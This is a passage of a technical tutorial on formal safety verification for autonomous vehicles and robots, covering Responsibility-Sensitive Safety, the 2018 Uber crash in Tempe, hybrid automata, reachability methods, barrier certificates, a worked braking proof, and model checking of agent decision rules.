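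Sideways movement has its own safe distance, and a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car follows another in the same lane and the gap becomes too short, the follower must brake. If two cars drive side by side and one drifts too close to the other, the drifting car must stop its sideways movement. Each car can compute its required response to every other car separately, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these responses never conflict. They also prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules.

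### Objections to the model

A single car is guaranteed not to be responsible for a collision, but it can still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another at a safe distance when the leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits that vehicle. The follower obeyed the rules, and the leading driver, who broke them, was not in the crash. To avoid this, the follower would always have to expect a stationary vehicle just ahead of its leader. At 30 m/s, even with braking of 10 m/s² and no delay, that requires a gap of 45 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that cars in ordinary motorway traffic keep much smaller gaps. They also require a car to swerve or brake if it can prevent an accident that someone else is causing, but this helps only if there is room.

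The rule for hidden pedestrians is more troubling. Under RSS, the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian, such as a child behind a parked car, will not jump into the road. Many people would say that a careful driver slows down in a street full of parked cars because a child might do exactly that. RSS partly addresses this objection by allowing the assumed limits on hidden road users to vary with the place. An authority could set stricter limits near a school, for example, but someone would then have to identify all such places.

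The parameters raise a similar problem. Every row in the table above has a valid proof, yet the gaps range from 22 m to 81.5 m. A manufacturer can shorten the gap by assuming that the car in front will brake more gently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a low b_max makes the assumptions fail more often, while a high one makes the car drive extremely defensively, and they want regulators to set the values. This is sensible, but it means that the proof doesn't settle the hardest part of the safety decision.

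*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS for describing the motion with equations but not stating the duties in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically. The article restates the duties as obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses the criticism for the motion by formalising RSS for driving in one direction along a lane. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove the absence of collisions. It also translates the model into Python code for simulation, so that a counterexample from a test can reveal an error in the model.

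Such checks are worthwhile even for simple arithmetic. For a standing pedestrian, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a delay of 0.5 seconds and both acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², and they correctly conclude that she needs 50 cm to stop. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, they give roughly 15 m with the same parameters, but their formula gives about 5 m. The error is on the cautious side, but an engineer who copied the number would have a requirement that doesn't follow from its stated assumptions.

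### The operational design domain

Many assumptions concern the road and the weather more than other people's conduct. The car industry collects them in the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, records the limits Uber had set for its test cars in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The cars could drive on premapped urban and rural roads but not on highways, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night, on dry or wet surfaces, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow.

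Each entry supplies a premise for the proof. If the domain includes wet roads, b in the pedestrian formula has to be the car's braking deceleration on a wet road. At 2.5 m/s² instead of 5, the car at 10 m/s needs 30 m instead of 20. An entry is useful only if someone or something notices when it stops being true. Uber's software could not start outside the mapped routes, but the company relied on the human operator to observe the weather limits. Leahy and colleagues add that a machine would need to distinguish between having left its domain and still being inside a domain that its model describes wrongly.

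### Assumptions that other parts must fulfil

Assume-guarantee reasoning breaks a large proof into smaller ones. Engineers state for each component what it guarantees and under which assumptions, verify each component separately, and then check that every assumption is covered by another component's guarantee or by the operational design domain. For the car that has to stop for a pedestrian, the statements could be:

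| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| perception | no heavy rain | reports every person within 60 m in 0.3 s |
| decision layer | the report arrives | sends a brake command within 0.2 s |
| brakes | the command arrives, dry road | reach 5 m/s² within 0.5 s |

The three times add up to the one-second response time in the pedestrian formula. The 60 m range limits the car to just under 20 m/s, so the list of operating conditions includes this speed limit as well as a dry road and no heavy rain.

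Two parties may also rely on each other. In RSS, every driver assumes that the others will respond properly and promises to do the same. This is sound for safety properties, although it looks circular, if each party relies only on what the others have done up to now. There can then be no first moment at which a party breaks its promise, so no party ever breaks one.

The method fails when nobody writes an assumption down. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with three components that each worked as intended. The planner generated paths, the steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism, and a safety system braked sharply if the vehicle left its path and came too close to an obstacle. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle accelerated from a low speed, couldn't steer sharply enough and drifted towards the barrier.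 The safety system slowed it down, which restricted the steering further, so the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. An analysis traced the behaviour to a poor choice of parameters for the planner's paths, which in effect required turns that the steering controller did not guarantee.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The street lights were on, the road was dry, and the software reported no sensor or system failure. The car was inside its operational design domain. Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the designers' model of the surroundings and the real world. In Tempe, the model was wrong about where people cross the road.

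The software predicted the path of each detected object partly from a goal that it assigned according to the object's label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Pedestrians near a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing, but pedestrians elsewhere had no goal. The software could still predict that someone would cross there, but only from her observed movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never did. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's previous positions and treated it as new. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

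| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
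| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

For most of this time, the car had enough room to stop. The recorded speeds put it about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 m to stop, even within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. The software did not brake because none of its predictions had the object crossing the road.

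The software finally recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so it had also designed the software to suppress braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car travelled nearly 19 m in that second. By then the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s², and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

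In assume-guarantee terms, the software assumed an attentive operator, but nothing guaranteed one. The suppression started without any alert. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but also noted that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation.

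RSS would have required the car to brake. Under RSS, a car must let a pedestrian cross if they enter the road at a safe distance, even without right of way, and this car was more than 100 m away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. However, the rule helps only if the perception layer reports that a person is crossing.

Before anyone died, Uber had evidence that the assumption was mistaken. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported meeting people who crossed away from crosswalks, and the company trained its operators for this situation. An explicit requirement such as "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" would have contradicted that training. In the software, the assumption was a missing entry in a list of goals, which is much harder for a reviewer to notice.

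After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk to the list of possible goals, kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, and stopped the software from suppressing braking. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes repair the known fault, but it is little help in judging whether other behaviour is still missing from the list, because the engineers already knew what the pedestrian would do when they wrote the new entry.

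## Proving that the physical motion stays safe

The corridor robot had six states, so a table was enough to find the ones it could reach. A real vehicle's position and speed change continuously, while its computer switches abruptly between manoeuvres such as cruising and braking. Engineers call this mixture a hybrid system, and a proof about it must cover infinitely many states.

### Modes, flows and jumps

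The standard model is the hybrid automaton. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, describe a machine whose state has a discrete part, one node of a finite graph, and a continuous part, a list of real numbers. Each node is a mode, such as "brake". The model gives every mode a law of motion for the numbers and a condition for staying in the mode. It gives every edge between modes a guard, the condition under which the machine may switch, and sometimes new values for some of the numbers. A run alternates between flows, during which time passes, and jumps, which take no time. (The literature calls the condition for staying in a mode its "invariant". That is not the same as an invariant of the whole system.)

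For example, the continuous state of a vehicle driving towards a stationary obstacle consists of the gap d, the speed v, the acceleration c and the time since the computer's last decision. The computer decides every 0.1 seconds.

| Mode | Law of motion | When the 0.1 s are over |
|---|---|---|
| free | the gap shrinks at speed v, and v changes at a rate c that the computer picks between −5 and +2 m/s² | the computer chooses "brake", or "free" if the guard allows it |
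| brake | the gap shrinks at speed v, and v falls at 5 m/s² until the vehicle stands | the same |

Like the corridor robot's model, this one is non-deterministic, because it leaves open the choice of c and, whenever the guard allows both modes, the choice of mode. The table doesn't yet include the guard because the goal is to find a safe one.

### What no algorithm can decide

Ideally, a program would take any hybrid automaton and any set of dangerous states and always report correctly whether the automaton can reach that set. A problem is decidable if some program always answers it correctly. Henzinger and colleagues found a class of automata for which this reachability problem is decidable, and showed that small extensions of the class make it undecidable.

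The class consists of initialised rectangular automata. In a rectangular automaton, each variable's rate of change stays between fixed limits in each mode, and guards compare variables only with constants. In one example, the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 cm per second with a valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second with it in the other. The automaton is initialised if every jump that changes the limits on a variable's rate also gives that variable a new value. The algorithm tracks each variable's lowest and highest possible values and translates these bounds into ordinary clocks.

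Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose variables are all ordinary clocks. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume without a reset, makes it undecidable. The proof uses clocks to simulate a machine with two whole-number counters, which can carry out any computation by adding one, subtracting one and testing for zero. It stores the counter value u as the clock value 2^(1−u), so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Subtracting one from the counter then means doubling the clock value.

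The stopwatch doubles a clock's value. Suppose a clock shows 0.5 at the start of a four-second round. The stopwatch copies this value and pauses. After 3.5 seconds the clock reaches 4, and the stopwatch resumes for the remaining 0.5 seconds, so it ends at 1. The counters can grow without limit even though no clock exceeds 4, because clock values can be arbitrarily small. If the "dangerous" state is the state where the simulated program ends, an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

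The braking vehicle lies outside the decidable class. Its speed follows different limits once it brakes, and no jump can reset the speed of a heavy object. The gap also shrinks at a rate that depends on the speed, so that rate has no fixed limits.

However, the theorem rules out only a method that gives a definite answer for every automaton in such a class. It still allows proofs about a particular vehicle, and methods that sometimes answer "unknown", as over-approximations do. For rectangular automata, a step-by-step search will eventually find any danger that exists, but it may run forever if there is none.

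A time limit makes reachability decidable for only some hybrid automata. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011), in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, proved that it does so for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease during a flow, which include automata with stopwatches. Such a model may jump any number of times even within one second, but they showed that a bounded number of jumps is enough to reach whatever is reachable. If some variables can rise and others fall, the problem is undecidable even with the time limit. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) instead tolerates a small error, so the answer is either "safe" or "unsafe if the model changes by at most δ". This is sensible, since nobody should trust a vehicle that a tiny change in the model would make unsafe.

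The remaining option is to let a person help with the proof. In *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, Platzer (2012) points out that for some very simple classes of hybrid system, no procedure is guaranteed to confirm every safe system or to expose every unsafe one. He sees an advantage in proofs that people can guide, because designers often know the invariant their design relies on.

### Pushing a set of states forward

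Set propagation is the continuous counterpart of the recursion for the corridor robot. A tool starts with a region that contains all initial states, computes a region that contains every state the system could be in one time step later, and repeats.

The simplest region is a box, which gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the vehicle is braking at between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², with a gap between 20 and 21 m and a speed between 9.8 and 10.2 m/s. After 0.1 seconds, the next box has a gap between 19.00 and 20.05 m and a speed between 9.25 and 9.75 m/s. The vehicle could hit something during the step, so the tool covers the whole step with a larger box, in which the gap runs from 19.00 to 21 m and the speed from 9.25 to 10.2 m/s. It compares this larger box with the dangerous set, then takes the next step from the smaller box. Where a box overlaps a guard, the tool continues the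 overlapping part in the next mode as well.

The new box contains states that the vehicle can't reach. Only the fastest, most weakly braked vehicle gets as close as 19.00 m, and it is then travelling at 9.75 m/s. But the box also contains a gap of 19.00 m at 9.25 m/s, because it doesn't preserve the relation between gap and speed. The extra states do little harm in one step, but they can build up from step to step.

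This build-up is called the wrapping effect. For example, a system might rotate every point of a plane by 45 degrees around the origin in each step, as a weight on a frictionless spring does in the plane of position and velocity, in suitable units. After the first step, a square one unit wide stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 ≈ 1.41 units wide. In each later step, the tool rotates the previous box and puts a new upright box around it.

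| Turns | Width of the true set | Width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

After eight turns the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. An obstacle five units from the centre would cause a false alarm, although no point of the square is ever more than 0.71 units from the centre. Smaller steps make the problem worse. With 360 turns of one degree each, the box becomes about 480 times as wide.

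Splitting the boxes reduces the effect, but a shape that can turn with the motion avoids it in this example. A zonotope consists of a centre point c and a list of arrows g₁, g₂, …, called generators. It contains every point that one can reach from the centre by adding each arrow multiplied by some number between −1 and 1:

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1

The square is a zonotope with one horizontal and one vertical arrow, each half a unit long. The tool turns the square by turning the two arrows. After eight turns, the arrows point in their original directions and the square has not grown.

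Disturbances such as wind are also easy to include. The tool has to add every possible disturbance to every possible state, which for zonotopes only means appending the disturbance's arrows to the list. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) says zonotopes suit reachability analysis because these two operations are fast to compute. The description is also compact. A zonotope with 20 arrows in five dimensions can have thousands of faces, but the computer stores only the arrows and the centre. The list grows with every disturbance, so tools occasionally replace many short arrows with a small box, which brings back some over-approximation.

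Zonotopes cannot have dents, but the reachable set of a system with nonlinear motion can bend like a banana. A zonotope that encloses such a set also contains the space on its hollow side, so an obstacle there causes a false alarm. Kochdumper and Althoff therefore use polynomial zonotopes, which can curve because their factors αᵢ can be multiplied together. Their format stores only the products that occur. It needs one generator for a set with 20 factors, whereas an earlier format needs about 30 million for the same set.

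A propagated set covers only the time for which the tool has computed it. If the tool shows that the system is safe for ten seconds, the system could still become unsafe after that, unless the set has returned to a region that the tool has already shown to be safe.

### Working backwards from the collision

Hamilton-Jacobi methods start from the dangerous set and compute the states from which the machine can no longer avoid it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The dangerous set contains all positions where they are closer than that. The backward reachable set contains every state from which they may come that close even if the pilot of one aircraft does everything possible to prevent it.

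The method treats this as a game between the control u and the disturbance w, which here is the other aircraft. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the dangerous set, counted as negative inside it. The value G(t, x) is the final g if the control does its best to make it large and the disturbance does its best to make it small. With f for the law of motion and ∇G for the direction in which G rises fastest, G satisfies the equation

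∂G/∂t + max_u min_w ∇G · f(x, u, w) = 0, with G(0, x) = g(x)

A computer solves the equation backwards from time 0, the end of the period. Where G is negative, the disturbance can force the machine into danger. Everywhere else, the control can prevent this, and the solution gives the control action that does so. This form of the equation covers only danger at the exact end of the period, so safety proofs use a variant that covers the whole period.

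The disturbance has an advantage in this game because it may react instantly to the control. Although wind doesn't respond to a pilot's commands, a guarantee has to cover every possible gust, including the one that happens to be worst for those commands.

For the vehicle in front of the obstacle, with braking of 5 m/s², the computation would reproduce the familiar stopping-distance curve. The lost states are those in which the gap is smaller than v²/10, which is 10 m at a speed of 10 m/s. The method raises few false alarms because it represents such curved boundaries without approximating them by a box or a zonotope, and because it works for nonlinear motion.

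The method becomes impractical with many variables because the standard solvers store G at every point of a grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values, five need 10 billion (80 gigabytes at eight bytes each) and six need a trillion. The twelve variables of a drone's position, orientation and velocities would need 10²⁴. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables and the computing time at seconds to minutes even for small problems. Engineers therefore generally run these computations in advance. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is meant to run on the robot in real time.

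Researchers have tried to avoid using a grid. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some large systems into several small ones. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train a neural network to approximate G and report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. Accuracy on benchmarks is not a proof, because the network may be wrong at a state that nobody examined. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) therefore treats assurance as a separate task after training.

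### A boundary that the motion cannot cross

Neither of these computations is necessary if someone can guess an invariant. For continuous motion, the invariant often takes the form of a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the state that meets four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state | the machine starts on the safe side |
| B(x) < 0 in every dangerous state | all the dangers lie on the other side |
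| ∇B(x) · f(x, w) ≥ 0 for every state x and every permitted disturbance w | B never falls while time passes |
| no jump leads from B ≥ 0 to B < 0 | a change of mode can't cross the boundary either |

(Less demanding versions allow B to fall as long as it is well above zero.) The conditions depend only on the current direction of motion, so they can be checked without solving the equations of motion, and the result holds for unlimited time.

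For a vehicle that brakes at b, a suitable function is B = d − v²/(2b), the gap minus the braking distance. While the vehicle brakes, the gap and the braking distance both shrink by v metres per second, so B stays constant. B falls while the vehicle accelerates, so the vehicle needs a reserve of B before it may accelerate.

A program can look for a barrier by treating B as a polynomial and searching for suitable coefficients. If the search fails, the system may be unsafe, or B may need a different form.

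Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving claims about hybrid systems. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) builds models of these systems from assignments, tests, differential equations, choices, sequences and repetitions. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of the system α. The logic's rules break a large claim into smaller ones. For example, P holds after every run of "α or β" if and only if it holds after every run of α and every run of β. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each proof step, and engineers have used it on ground robots, railways and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

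Platzer's introductory example shows why this strictness is useful. A ball drops from height H and bounces, and the claim is that it always stays between the ground and H. Written as a formula, the claim is false because the ball could start with an upward speed, and at 2 m/s it would rise 20 cm above H. The formula also leaves open whether gravity pulls downwards and whether the ground speeds the ball up. Platzer makes the claim provable by adding that the ball starts at rest, that gravity is positive and that each bounce exactly reverses the ball's velocity. The last assumption is stricter than necessary and mainly simplifies the notation, since a ball that loses speed at each bounce also never rises above H. But the proof needs some assumptions of this kind, and a human reader may take them for granted without noticing.

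### The braking proof in full

The braking vehicle is simple enough to prove by hand. Let b = 5 m/s² be its braking, a = 2 m/s² its highest acceleration and T = 0.1 s the length of a decision cycle. The invariant is that the vehicle can still stop:

v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2b)

If this holds and the vehicle is moving, the gap is greater than zero. This is the property "if v > 0, then d > 0", which expressed "do not hit" in the pedestrian example.

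The guard has to ensure that the vehicle can still stop after one more cycle, whatever it does in that cycle. In the worst case it accelerates at a for the whole time T and then has to brake. This is the RSS rule for a standing car ahead, with the cycle time as the response time, so the vehicle may enter the free mode only if

d ≥ v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)²/(2b)

At 10 m/s the vehicle covers 1.01 m in the cycle and reaches 10.2 m/s, then needs 10.404 m to stop. So the obstacle must be at least 11.414 m away. It remains to prove that a computer that applies the rule in every cycle never causes a collision with the obstacle, however long the vehicle drives.

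The proof is by induction over the cycles. The invariant must hold at the start, so the proof does not cover a vehicle that begins 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s.

Now suppose the invariant holds at the beginning of some cycle and the computer chooses to brake. After t seconds the gap is d − v·t + ½·b·t², and the braking distance is

(v − b·t)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) − v·t + ½·b·t²

The gap and the braking distance have changed by the same amount, so the gap is still at least as large as the braking distance. This is true at every moment of the cycle until the vehicle stops, after which it does not hit anything.

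If the computer chooses the free mode with some acceleration c, the gap after t seconds is d − v·t − ½·c·t² and the speed is v + c·t. The invariant then requires

d ≥ v·t + ½·c·t² + (v + c·t)²/(2b)

For a moving vehicle, the right-hand side never decreases as c or t increases, so it is largest when c = a and t = T, where it equals the right-hand side of the guard. The invariant therefore holds throughout this cycle too. In both cases the invariant still holds when the next cycle begins, so the same argument applies to each of the 36,000 cycles in an hour of driving.

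In differential dynamic logic, with J for the invariant, the claim reads:

J → [((brake ∪ free) ; drive)∗] (if v > 0, then d > 0)

The symbol ∪ stands for the choice between modes, the semicolon for "and then", and the star for any number of repetitions. The guard test is part of "free".

The guard treats every acceleration in the free mode alike. With c in place of a, the same formula shows which accelerations are safe at each distance. At 10 m/s it gives:

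| Gap | Accelerations proved safe |
|---|---|
| 11.414 m or more | −5 to +2 m/s² |
| 11.206 m | −5 to +1 m/s² |
| 11.000 m | −5 to 0 m/s² |
| 10.000 m | −5 m/s² only |
| less than 10 m | none |

The control envelope is the set of all these permitted combinations of state and action. A planner may choose freely within it, to save energy or make the ride smoother, and the proof holds without anyone analysing the planner. Engineers can therefore replace the planner and keep the proof. The envelope can also serve as a monitor during operation.

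Suppose the vehicle is 12 m from the obstacle, moving at 10 m/s, and the planner accelerates as hard as it can. After one cycle, the gap is 10.99 m and the speed is 10.2 m/s. Accelerating fully for another cycle and then braking to a stop would take 11.85 m, which is more than the gap. If the vehicle brakes fully now, it stops after 10.40 m, 59 cm short of the obstacle.

### The same proof with weak brakes

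Now let the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², because they are worn or the road is wet. The vehicle is exactly at the limit of 11.414 m, accelerates for one cycle as the proof allows, and then brakes. It has 10.404 m left at 10.2 m/s, and it reaches the obstacle at

√(10.2² − 2 × 3 × 10.404) ≈ 6.5 m/s

That is about 23 km/h. The proof is still correct for the model, but the vehicle no longer matches the model. The computer could detect the difference after one cycle of braking, because the speed falls by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. By then it is too late, because the vehicle needs about 17 m to stop.

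With b = 3, the guard at 10 m/s requires 18.35 m. The engineers don't need a new proof, because the induction holds for any positive b, but they do need to know the right value. If they choose a cautious one, the vehicle will brake much earlier than necessary on a dry road.

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (Xie, Raimondo and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs to bound the states that a system with unknown equations can reach. The method finds all linear models that could have produced the recordings, given a limit on the noise, and propagates the states under all of them at once. The resulting set certainly contains every state the system can reach, but it can be much too large if the recordings are uninformative. Xie and colleagues therefore also choose the inputs during recording so that the data are more informative, which noticeably tightened the set for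 a system with five variables. The set covers only the system as it was during the recordings, so one computed from data on new brakes may not hold once they wear.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Automation | Time covered | Variables | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set propagation | high | limited, unless the set returns to a safe region | cost often grows only polynomially | from wrapping, merged arrows and changes of mode |
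| Hamilton-Jacobi on a grid | high | usually limited | about five or six | few, but the grid adds numerical error |
| barrier certificate | automatic search for some forms of B | unlimited | depends on the form of B | a failed search settles nothing |
| proof in KeYmaera X | a person often supplies the invariant | unlimited | difficult arithmetic sets the limit | a failed proof may only mean a weak invariant |

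Set propagation is usually the practical choice for a system with many variables. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) notes that it also dominates the field's annual tool competition. Hamilton-Jacobi methods are better suited to a small system with an awkwardly shaped dangerous set. A symbolic proof, like the one for the braking vehicle, takes more human work, but it covers every combination of speed, brakes and cycle time at once, whereas a numerical tool has to start again for each new value.

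The tools also differ in how easily their results can be trusted. KeYmaera X relies on a few rules that people can check once. A fast propagation tool is a large program that rounds its numbers, and according to Hellwig and colleagues, nobody has formally verified one that uses zonotopes. A rounding error could therefore cause such a tool to report an unsafe system as safe.

Their pipeline uses an unverified tool to search for a region of states and a control envelope, then checks the result with KeYmaera X. The region and envelope must have three properties: every permitted action is within the machine's limits, the machine is back in the region at the end of each cycle, and it stays safe in between. Hellwig and colleagues prove in differential dynamic logic that these properties guarantee safety for any number of cycles. The argument is the same as for the braking vehicle, except that a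 computer found the region.

The pipeline then rounds the tool's numbers to exact fractions and bounds the motion during one cycle by a polynomial plus or minus a proven error. The last step is to show that one zonotope lies inside another. KeYmaera X's general procedure for arithmetic is too slow for this, because the zonotopes typically have ten to twenty arrows. The pipeline instead uses a witness, a list of numbers that expresses the inner zonotope's arrows in terms of the outer one's. In one dimension, for example, an arrow of length 1 is 0.5 times an arrow of length 2, and it fits because 0.5 is less than 1. An optimiser finds the numbers quickly, and KeYmaera X checks them using only multiplication and addition.

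So far this is more a promising design than a finished tool. Hellwig and colleagues try it on a moving point mass and a jet engine, each with only two state variables, and check by eye that the zonotopes fit, although their theorem would allow a formal check. The exact proof for the point mass also appears to leave out the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.1 m/s² can change the speed by 0.01 m/s in a 0.1-second cycle, but the published error bound for the speed is only 0.0000001 m/s. The proof would then cover a system with less disturbance than the one for which the numerical tool computed the envelope.

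## Checking the program that chooses what to do

The control envelope of the braking vehicle lets the decision layer choose any action that leaves the vehicle able to stop. It doesn't cover requirements about the choice itself, such as "change lanes only to the side you have indicated" or "never land on people". A car can break the first requirement in a smooth manoeuvre that hits nothing. To check such requirements, engineers have to examine the program that makes the choices, and whether they succeed depends largely on how that program is written.

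### Beliefs, goals and plans

Some decision layers consist of explicit rules about beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "thruster x is broken", that the program treats as true, though it may be false. A goal is something the program has to bring about, and an intention is a goal for which it has selected a plan. Computer scientists call such a program a rational agent, or a BDI agent (for beliefs, desires and intentions).

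In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues write their agents in a language called Gwendolen. Each plan in an agent has a trigger, a guard and a body. In one plan from their cruise control, the trigger is the goal of driving at the speed limit, the guard is the belief that the car may accelerate, and the body is to accelerate and then wait. The plans never receive raw sensor readings, because a separate program, the abstraction engine, turns a number such as a fuel pressure into a belief such as "thruster x is broken".

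Because of this separation, Dennis and colleagues can check the agent without modelling the road or the spacecraft. They read the abstraction engine's code to see which beliefs can arrive from outside, then replace the outside world with a generator that adds and removes those beliefs at random. Each time the agent acts, the model checker follows every combination the generator could produce, so it covers both success and failure of the action. The checker runs the agent program itself, which is slow but avoids having to translate the program into a model first.

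The safety claims in the motion proofs had the form □¬bad, where □ stands for "at all times" and ¬ for "not". Dennis and colleagues instead prove □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes". The agent never chooses what it believes to be unsafe, but it may still choose something unsafe if its beliefs are wrong.

### A drone with three beliefs

Suppose a delivery drone has three yes/no beliefs: the battery is low, the radio link is lost, and there are people below. Its program has one rule to land if the battery is low and another to return if the link is lost. Landing takes priority if both rules apply, and the drone continues its delivery if neither does.

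| Battery low | Link lost | People below | Action | "Never land on people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | continue | kept |
| no | no | yes | continue | kept |
| no | yes | no | return | kept |
| no | yes | yes | return | kept |
| yes | no | no | land | kept |
| yes | no | yes | land | broken |
| yes | yes | no | land | kept |
| yes | yes | yes | land | broken |

Two of the eight combinations break the requirement. The obvious repair is to add a rule above the others that sends the drone to clear ground when the battery is low and people are below. With this rule, the drone never chooses to land while it believes people are below. The proof remains correct even if the camera misses someone in the shade and the drone lands on her.

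The wording of the property matters too. A drone that lands with its camera off has no belief about whether people are below. It satisfies "never lands while it believes that people are below", but not the stricter "lands only if it believes that nobody is below". When Dennis and colleagues introduce their method, they give a formula of the stricter kind but paraphrase it as the weaker one, that the agent never believes that something bad happens.

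After the repair, the drone also needs enough charge to reach clear ground and land there. Suppose that flying uses 4% of the battery per minute, clear ground is never more than 600 m away, and the drone flies at 10 m/s and takes half a minute to land. In still air it needs at most 1.5 minutes, or 6% of the battery. Against a headwind of 5 m/s, the flight alone can take two minutes, so the drone may need 10%. If the low-battery warning comes at 8%, the drone could reach clear ground in that wind with no charge left to land.

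Checking the rules cannot reveal this problem because they represent "low" only as true or false. Only the motion model can provide the missing guarantee that at least 10% of the charge remains when the belief "battery low" first appears. The 600 m limit is an assumption about the map and may well be false in a city centre.

As with the corridor robot's arrival, proving that the drone eventually lands requires an assumption about people, for example that they stay off the clear ground for the two and a half minutes the drone needs.

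### A rescue robot, satellites and a cruise control

In the simplest of the three systems that Dennis and colleagues checked, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. They then added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square, it is always right about which square it is in, and the person doesn't move. From these, they used an automatic logic prover to derive that the robot actually finds the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two may keep missing each other.

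The second system was a group of satellites that fly in formation. Satellites in low orbits are in contact with a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so they have to handle many faults alone. Each simulated satellite had thrusters along three axes, x, y and z, with two fuel lines per thruster, and could switch lines if one broke. Dennis and colleagues ran the checks on a dual-core laptop:

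| Agent | Property, under stated assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| one satellite, no faults | eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| one satellite, thruster x may fail | the same | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| one satellite, any thruster may fail | eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| leader of four satellites | eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
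| leader, changing formation | after a square, eventually believes they have formed a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

One assumption is that route planning succeeds. Another, in the second row, is that switching fuel lines fixes the fault. The rate in the third row is about 3.5 states per second. Extending the second row's stronger property to all three thrusters made the problem too large to construct in a reasonable time.

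The slow search still found errors that testing had missed. Engineers on another project had written the satellite code without verification in mind. They had tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on physical models in a laboratory. Model checking showed that the agent lacked plans for some rapid changes, for example when a repaired thruster reported a fault again, or when a report of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre.

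Writing the properties takes care as well. One requirement was that the leader never assigns the same satellite to two positions at once. The published formula only requires that a satellite on the left isn't also assigned to both the middle and the right, so a leader that assigned it to the left and the middle would satisfy it. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix the formula.

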